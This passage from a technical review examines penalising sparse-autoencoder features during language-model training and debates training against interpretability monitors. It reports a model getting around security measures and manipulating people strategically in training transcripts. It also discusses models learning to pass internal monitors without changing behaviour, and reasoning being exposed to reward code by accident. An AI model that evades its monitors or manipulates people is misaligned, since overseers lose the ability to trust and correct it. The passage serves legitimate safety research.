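Another option is to penalise everything in the subspace that the features span, using $\beta\lVert Q^{\top}h \rVert_2^2$, with $Q$ built from the chosen decoder directions as in CAFT's projection. Duplicate features don't change $Q$, and it doesn't matter how the dictionary splits a concept as long as the chosen features span the same space.

The subspace also reaches beyond the features on the list. Bussmann and colleagues point out that when a general feature splits, each narrower one carries the general direction inside its own. Suppose the three virus features have decoder directions

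$$d_i = 0.8\,p + 0.6\,c_i,$$

where $p$ is the shared infection direction, $c_i$ is specific to each feature, and all four are at right angles and of length one. The top two features span a plane. Its only direction that overlaps with $p$ or $d_3$ is $s = d_1 + d_2$, whose squared length is 3.28. The share of each vector's squared length that lies in the plane is

$$\frac{(p \cdot s)^2}{3.28} = \frac{1.6^2}{3.28} = 0.78, \qquad \frac{(d_3 \cdot s)^2}{3.28} = \frac{1.28^2}{3.28} = 0.50.$$

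So a penalty on the plane covers half of the laboratory feature, even though nobody selected that feature. It also covers 78% of the infection direction, which is needed for health advice. The same overlap fills the gap and causes the side effects, so the developer can't fill the gap without causing the side effects unless they first remove $p$ from the subspace.

Two methods use subspaces of SAE features in training. CAFT projects the subspaces out of the forward pass. *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* (2025) uses a subspace in the unlearning objective. Its method pushes the residual stream on target text into a subspace orthogonal to the directions relevant to the target, and restricts weight updates to the relevant subspace. Both methods still require choosing features, because neither acts on directions outside the span of the chosen features.

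### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka SAEs address absorption when the dictionary is trained. Bussmann and colleagues order the features and require the first few to reconstruct the activations on their own, then the first few thousand, and so on:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \Big\lVert h - b_{\text{dec}} - \sum_{i \le m} a_i d_i \Big\rVert_2^2 .$$

$\mathcal{M}$ is a list of sizes, ranging from 2,048 to 65,536 for Gemma 2 2B. A general feature early in the order still has to fire on "Lily", because the smaller reconstructions don't include the later, more specific feature.

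With 40 active features per token on average, the nested SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an otherwise similar SAE. It needed one feature per first letter instead of three. It was also better at removing an unwanted cue, such as gender, from a classifier trained to predict professions. But it explained 70% of the variance instead of 72% and took about 50% longer to train.

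All of these tests used a fixed language model, so they don't show how a nested dictionary behaves inside a training loss. In the virus example, a nested dictionary would probably contain a general virus feature that is also active on "Ebola", so a penalty on that feature would apply to every virus. But the narrower features would carry less of the general direction, so penalising only "viruses in people" might leave much of the knowledge in place. Penalising the general feature would again harm any unrelated text that activates it.

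Nesting doesn't guarantee a clean general feature either. *HiPACE* (2026) analyses a theoretical model with a single feature at the first level, and finds that this feature matches the parent concept only under an additional assumption, because the average input mixes the parent's direction with its children's. *SAE++* (2026), which works with multimodal models, argues that errors in the early features spread because every larger reconstruction reuses those features. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nested training doesn't ensure the same features recur from run to run.

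Researchers could test a nested dictionary in a training loss without having to train the dictionary themselves. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) describes Gemma Scope 2, a public collection of SAEs for Gemma 3 that were trained with a Matryoshka loss.

### Using several SAEs

Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. For a feature penalty, that means tuning the size and judging it by the model's behaviour after training, not by how tidy the features look.

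A developer could also combine several SAEs for the same layer. CRISP and SASFT both train with more than one SAE, but each SAE belongs to a different layer, so the extra SAEs don't protect against gaps in any one SAE's dictionary. The evidence on same-layer combinations comes from analysis of the SAEs themselves. Jedryszek and Crook mention Mutual Feature Regularization, which trains several SAEs side by side and encourages them to learn similar features.

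Penalising matching features from every SAE should improve coverage. If two SAEs each miss 5% of the virus tokens independently, both miss only 0.25%. The true figure is probably higher, since both SAEs learn from the same data and may absorb the same common words. With nine SAEs, a simple sum would also give a feature found in all of them nine times the weight of a feature found in only one, so the penalty would have to average each set of matches first.

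Keeping only the features that recur across seeds makes the penalty more reproducible, but it discards some useful ones. For example, Paulo and Belrose couldn't match a feature for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, although its description predicted its activity well.

Holding one SAE back as a check may be more practical. The developer trains with a penalty from the first SAE, then looks for virus features in a second one with a different random start. If those features are still active on "Ebola" or on laboratory methods, the penalty has missed something that couldn't be detected with the first SAE. Gemma Scope is a poor source for the second SAE because its SAEs share a seed, so the developer might have to train one.

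## Missing features and training against a frozen dictionary

A second SAE can reveal features that the first one missed, but some of what a model represents may be missing from every available dictionary. Even when a dictionary has the right feature, a penalty on it constrains only one direction out of thousands, and the dictionary may fit the model less well as training changes it. Some researchers also object to feature penalties because training on features may make them useless for inspecting models.

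### What the dictionary leaves out

*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) reports that a public SAE for Gemma 2 2B, the model used in many of the experiments above, fails to explain 26.7% of the variance in the activations, while one for the newer Gemma 3 1B fails to explain only 1.1%. The lower figure may make the newer SAE look better than it is. A few very large directions can account for most of a model's variance, so an SAE that reconstructs those well gets a low figure even if it misses many smaller ones.

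Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied this unexplained part in public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. They found the matrix $B$ that best predicts the reconstruction error from the activation itself, which splits the error into a linear part and a remainder:

$$h - \hat h = Bh + n(h).$$

The linear part accounted for 15–72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. Engels and colleagues take this to mean that the SAE mostly fails to learn some large subspaces. A probe that predicted only the size of the error explained 70–95% of the variance in its squared length.

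In the middle layers of both Gemma models, the linear part shrank as the SAE got wider, while the remainder stayed about the same size at a given level of sparsity. In other layers, the remainder also shrank somewhat. Engels and colleagues infer that the linear part contains features that a small SAE hasn't learned yet. To test this, they trained a new SAE on each part. The SAE for the linear part left 54% of the variance unexplained, compared with 59% for the remainder, and its features scored about five percentage points higher on interpretability. Both differences are in the predicted direction but fairly small.

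If they are right, a wider dictionary will supply some of the missing concepts but will never represent the remainder, which may consist of nonlinear functions of features the SAE already has. A better encoder doesn't help much either. When they kept the decoder and searched for a better combination of features at each token, total unexplained variance fell by 3–5%, but the remainder hardly changed. The model uses the missing information, since adding back either part of the error improved next-token prediction roughly in proportion to that part's size.

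Larger SAEs also did badly on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones, so a developer who uses a larger SAE from the same collection to check for gaps may find that it has the same weaknesses.

Whether an SAE learns a concept depends partly on how often the concept occurs. Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, cited by Engels and colleagues, found that frequency predicted this for groups of concepts such as chemical elements, cities and foods. This is a problem for unlearning, which often targets rare, specialised knowledge. PISCES, the method that edits weights through features, had this problem with uranium.

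Some methods do account for the reconstruction error. SAE-FT, the method for CLIP, penalises any change the dictionary can't express, and CRISP's retain loss compares whole residual-stream vectors. But both terms protect what should stay the same, and neither can suppress a concept that has no feature.

### How many directions a penalty constrains

Some linear algebra shows how little of the residual stream a feature penalty controls. This result and the next are illustrations, not experimental findings.

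Take a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE and a penalty on the activations of $k$ features with encoder rows $e_1, \dots, e_k$. The penalty depends on the residual stream only through the $k$ numbers $e_i \cdot h$. Any change $\delta$ that satisfies

$$e_i \cdot \delta = 0 \quad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, k$$

therefore leaves the penalty exactly as it was. These are $k$ linear equations in as many unknowns as the stream has dimensions. In Gemma 2 2B, with 2,304 dimensions, a penalty on 20 features leaves at least 2,284 directions free, or 99% of them. SASFT's two features per layer leave 2,302. (With TopK the result is less exact, because a change along a free direction can push a chosen feature out of the $k$ largest.)

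The count doesn't measure how much knowledge survives, since most of the free directions may have nothing to do with the concept. A better measure is how much of the concept lies in the space that the chosen encoder rows span. Suppose the average vectors for texts with and without the concept are 10 units apart, and a share $s$ of the squared distance lies in that space. If training removes that share and nothing else, the distance that remains is

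$$10\sqrt{1 - s}.$$

For $s = 0.5$ this is 7.1 units, and for $s = 0.9$ it is 3.2. A linear probe might still separate the two kinds of text easily. Training changes weights, which can alter many directions at once, so a penalty may remove more than calculated here. But a developer can calculate $s$ before training from the encoder rows and two averages, and a low value would be a good reason to look for more features.

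### Silencing a feature without removing its direction

The second illustration concerns the difference between a feature's encoder and its decoder. Let $e$ and $d$ be the two directions, each of length one, with an angle $\theta$ between them. Suppose the residual stream consists of $c$ units of $d$ and the encoder has no bias, so the pre-activation is $c\cos\theta$. The smallest change that brings this to zero is a move along $e$:

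$$h' = c\,d - (c\cos\theta)\,e, \qquad d \cdot h' = c - c\cos^2\theta = c\sin^2\theta.$$

The feature is now silent, but a share $\sin^2\theta$ of its decoder component remains.

| Cosine between encoder and decoder | Decoder component left |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% |
| 0.9 | 19% |
| 0.7 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 75% |
| 0.2 | 96% |

The "Ebola" example in the previous section was a case of this, with a cosine of 0.71.

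A JumpReLU threshold leaves slightly more, because the feature turns off before its pre-activation reaches zero. With $c = 4$ and a cosine of 0.5, the pre-activation is 2. If the threshold is 0.5, moving 1.5 units along $e$ turns the feature off and leaves 3.25 of the original 4 units (81%).

Later layers take the residual stream as input, not the SAE's activations, so they can still use whatever remains there. Training may well go beyond the smallest change and stop earlier layers from writing the concept at all. The activation alone can't show which of these happened. Measuring $d \cdot h$ on the target set before and after training would be an additional check that takes little compute. CAFT's projection avoids the problem by removing the decoder direction itself.

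### No gradient after a feature turns off

A penalty on activations has no gradient where a feature is inactive, as in the opening section's worked example. With a ReLU feature, the penalty therefore stops lowering the pre-activation once it falls below zero. If the pre-activation is −0.01, a later increase of 0.02 would turn the feature back on.

This could be one reason CRISP's models relearned so quickly, but the evidence is weak because RMU's loss has no such cut-off and its models regained almost as much of their lost accuracy.

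A developer could keep the penalty active for longer by adding a margin $m$ and using $\text{ReLU}(z_i + m)$, which pushes the pre-activation down until it reaches $-m$. SASFT's thresholds for each language can be negative, which has a similar effect. A margin makes accidental reactivation less likely, but it is a poor way to remove the decoder component when the encoder and decoder point in different directions. In the example with $c = 4$ and a cosine of 0.5, removing the whole component by moving along $e$ would take 8 units and bring the pre-activation from 2 to −6. The vector would grow from 4 units long to 6.9, so the edit would add more to the stream than it removed.

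### Whether an SAE still fits after fine-tuning

Training against a frozen dictionary assumes that its features keep their meaning as the model changes. The 2024 post *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* tested this for chat training. SAEs for the middle layers of Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B transferred well in both directions between the base and chat models. On Mistral, replacing the chat model's activations with the base SAE's reconstructions raised the prediction loss by 0.10, compared with 0.08 for an SAE fitted to the chat model. Although these increases were similar, the base SAE explained only 61% of the variance in the chat model's activations, compared with 69% for the fitted one.

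The researchers also found two exceptions. First, transferred SAEs failed on unusually long activation vectors, such as those at the token that marks the start of a text. These vectors were fewer than 1% of activations, but the errors spread to later computation, so the researchers left these activations out of much of their analysis. Second, the SAEs didn't transfer on the first version of Gemma 2B.

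Transfer may also depend on the layer. *DLM-Scope* (2026) tested Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked text over several steps. SAEs trained on the base model worked almost as well in the instruction-tuned model as SAEs trained on that model at five layers, from near the start to fairly late in the network, but not at the deepest layer. If ordinary language models behave the same way, the layers where these penalties work best may also be where a frozen dictionary stops fitting the model soonest, since SASFT uses the last two layers and FPO worked best near the output.

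Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that individual features stay the same. Chopra fine-tuned the chat version of Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks, compared the models through frozen SAEs, and found that features diverged more than raw activations. Individual features can change even when the vectors stay similar overall, because a vector is much larger than most of its parts. For example, two vectors of length 100 with a cosine similarity of 0.99 are 14 units apart, which is enough to turn a feature with an activation of 5 or 10 on or off.

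Chopra argues that because the SAE stays fixed, any change in its output reflects a real change in the model. This is true, but it doesn't show that the feature's label still applies. If the "virus" feature activates less after training, a frozen SAE can't show on its own whether the model represents viruses less or represents them in a slightly different direction.

*How Pruning Reshapes Features* gives a rough idea of how much the type of change matters. It applied official SAEs to models after pruning, which sets some weights to zero. Removing the smallest 30% of weights in Gemma 2 2B raised unexplained variance from 26.7% to 36.9% and reduced the average number of active features from 89 to 53. Removing the same share with Wanda, a pruning method that also considers the activations each weight multiplies, raised unexplained variance only to 28.3% and slightly increased the number of active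 features.

These figures come from pruning and don't carry over directly to fine-tuning, but they show that a feature count can fall by 40% without anyone penalising a feature. If something similar happened during training, the feature penalty would fall too, and the developer might wrongly conclude that penalising the features had worked. Tracking some unrelated features alongside the chosen ones is a useful control.

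None of these studies examined a model trained against its own SAE. A penalty acts directly on the encoder's outputs, so the dictionary could go out of date faster than in ordinary fine-tuning. Recording reconstruction error throughout a run, separately for target and retain text, would show whether it does.

### The cost of refitting

A developer could refit the SAE to the changed model. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025) shows that a short adjustment can take little compute. Karvonen trained SAEs in the usual way, but for the final 25 million tokens he added a loss term that compares the model's predictions with and without the SAE. This took only a few percent of a typical training budget and removed 20–50% of the extra prediction loss that the SAE causes. LoRA and simple linear adapters helped about as much. Combining methods didn't add their gains together,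 so the methods probably all correct the same error.

Karvonen's SAEs were for a model that hadn't changed, so his result is only a rough guide to how much compute refitting after fine-tuning would take. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models with Model Stitching* also gives only indirect evidence. It used a linear map and an offset to transfer an SAE from a small model to a larger one, and training from that starting point could take 50% less compute than training from scratch. Two versions of one model should be more alike than two models of different sizes, so refitting after fine-tuning may well take even less.

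Refitting the SAE takes computation, and someone then has to recheck the labels and the list of penalised features, because a feature may have moved or split. Refitting during training also changes the objective partway through, which makes it harder to tell whether a fall in the penalty comes from a change in the model or from the new SAE.

Another approach is to learn one dictionary for both the base model and the fine-tuned model. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) uses crosscoders, which represent each concept with one direction in each model. This helps researchers see which concepts shifted and which are new. A crosscoder needs the fine-tuned model, so it suits inspection after training better than a penalty during it.

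### Training on signals that people also use for inspection

Refitting raises a larger disagreement over whether features should be used in training at all. If features are useful for finding out what a model has learned, a developer may want to keep them out of training, because training on them could make them less reliable for that purpose. Both sides accept that a model trained against an internal monitor can learn to pass it without changing its behaviour, but they disagree about whether this rules out every use of features in training.

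The post *Goodfire and training on interpretability* warns that optimisation pressure on an interpretability technique eventually degrades it. Some researchers call training on such signals "the most forbidden technique". *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* accepts the warning for straightforward uses in language models but still supports research on such training. Its main argument is an analogy with the human brain. People feel good when they *believe* that a distant friend is happy, so an innate reward seems to respond to what the brain's learned model represents. The analogy suggests that such training can work in principle, but gives little guidance on how to do it with a language model.

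Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, a February 2026 essay by Tom McGrath, argues for using interpretability in training. Goodfire is an interpretability company and has a commercial interest in the question. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, it announced this research agenda along with a $150 million fundraise at a $1.25 billion valuation.

McGrath's example is a text in which the model does mathematics while talking like a pirate. Ordinary training on it teaches both habits. To see what an example would teach, Goodfire scores each feature by

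$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} a_i(h_t)\,(d_i \cdot g_t),$$

where $g_t$ is the gradient of the training loss with respect to the residual stream at token $t$. The score shows which features the update would affect most, and a developer could then choose to keep the change to mathematics and discard the pirate voice. The essay says that algorithms for this exist but doesn't describe one.

According to the essay, projecting a concept's direction out of the gradient will eventually fail if the data requires the model to learn that concept. The essay therefore recommends "not fighting backprop", which means changing what the model learns without opposing what the data requires.

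The emergent misalignment experiments fit this advice reasonably well. A model can learn to write insecure code without becoming malicious in general, so CAFT and GRASP didn't have to stop it from learning its task. The essay's "eventually" also fits, since misalignment returned under BLOCK-EM's penalty when training continued for more epochs. A short training run may therefore make a method look more durable than it is.

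Goodfire's own evidence comes from a different kind of training. To reduce hallucinations, it used a probe to supply rewards in reinforcement learning, but ran the probe on a frozen copy of the model. The company says this kept working over billions of tokens of training, and that the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model. Goodfire published the work later that month as *Features as Rewards*.

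A frozen copy also keeps the dictionary from becoming outdated, since the copy never changes. But it processes only the text that the trained model writes, so the reward can't depend on anything that happens inside the trained model. The method's success is encouraging for grading outputs this way, but it is little evidence about CRISP or SASFT, whose gradients pass through the detector into the model being trained.

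How much a developer could lose also depends on the feature. SASFT may make Chinese features less reliable, but developers don't need them to detect language switching, because a short program can count Chinese characters in the output. The toxic persona feature, however, rose before the model's answers changed, so a developer who penalises it may lose an early warning that no test of the answers provides.

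Goodfire proposes to train with one set of tools and test with another. Training needs tools that use little compute, such as SAEs, while a test before release can use slower ones, including AI agents that investigate a model at length. Goodfire concedes that the most successful tools so far share an assumption about how models represent concepts, which limits how independent the test can be. The same limit applies to the previous section's suggestion of holding back a second SAE. The second SAE can catch gaps specific to the first dictionary, but both will probably miss anything that SAEs in general represent badly. Goodfire says all these solutions are hypothetical and would need extensive testing before use in a frontier training run.

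### What laboratories say they do

In an April 2026 risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic says it doesn't train against monitoring based on activations or on chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers). It lists two exceptions, both involving chains of thought. Filters with access to the reasoning had screened some fine-tuning data from earlier models, and a technical error let reward code access the reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes.

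Anthropic still uses features to monitor training. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the model's system card, an automated pipeline flagged training transcripts in which a feature's activation was in the top 1%. It found episodes of strategic manipulation and of the model getting around security measures. Anthropic says that when it finds a problem, it looks for the root cause, builds a simple separate test that reproduces the problem, and trains on data that differs from both that test and the original monitoring. The monitors therefore influence training, but much less directly than they would through a loss term.

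Anthropic's statement is also specifically about monitors, so it doesn't clearly rule out a penalty on a feature that no monitor uses. Qwen Team went further in published experiments, using repetition features to produce training examples.

Even a clear policy can fail. The error with the reward code also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that the error significantly reduces confidence in what the models' reasoning reveals about their intentions, though it credits Anthropic for reporting the problem openly. The same mistake may be less likely with activations, because a reward program normally receives text and someone would have to pass it the activations deliberately. A laboratory that already computes feature activations to monitor training would have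 less of this protection.
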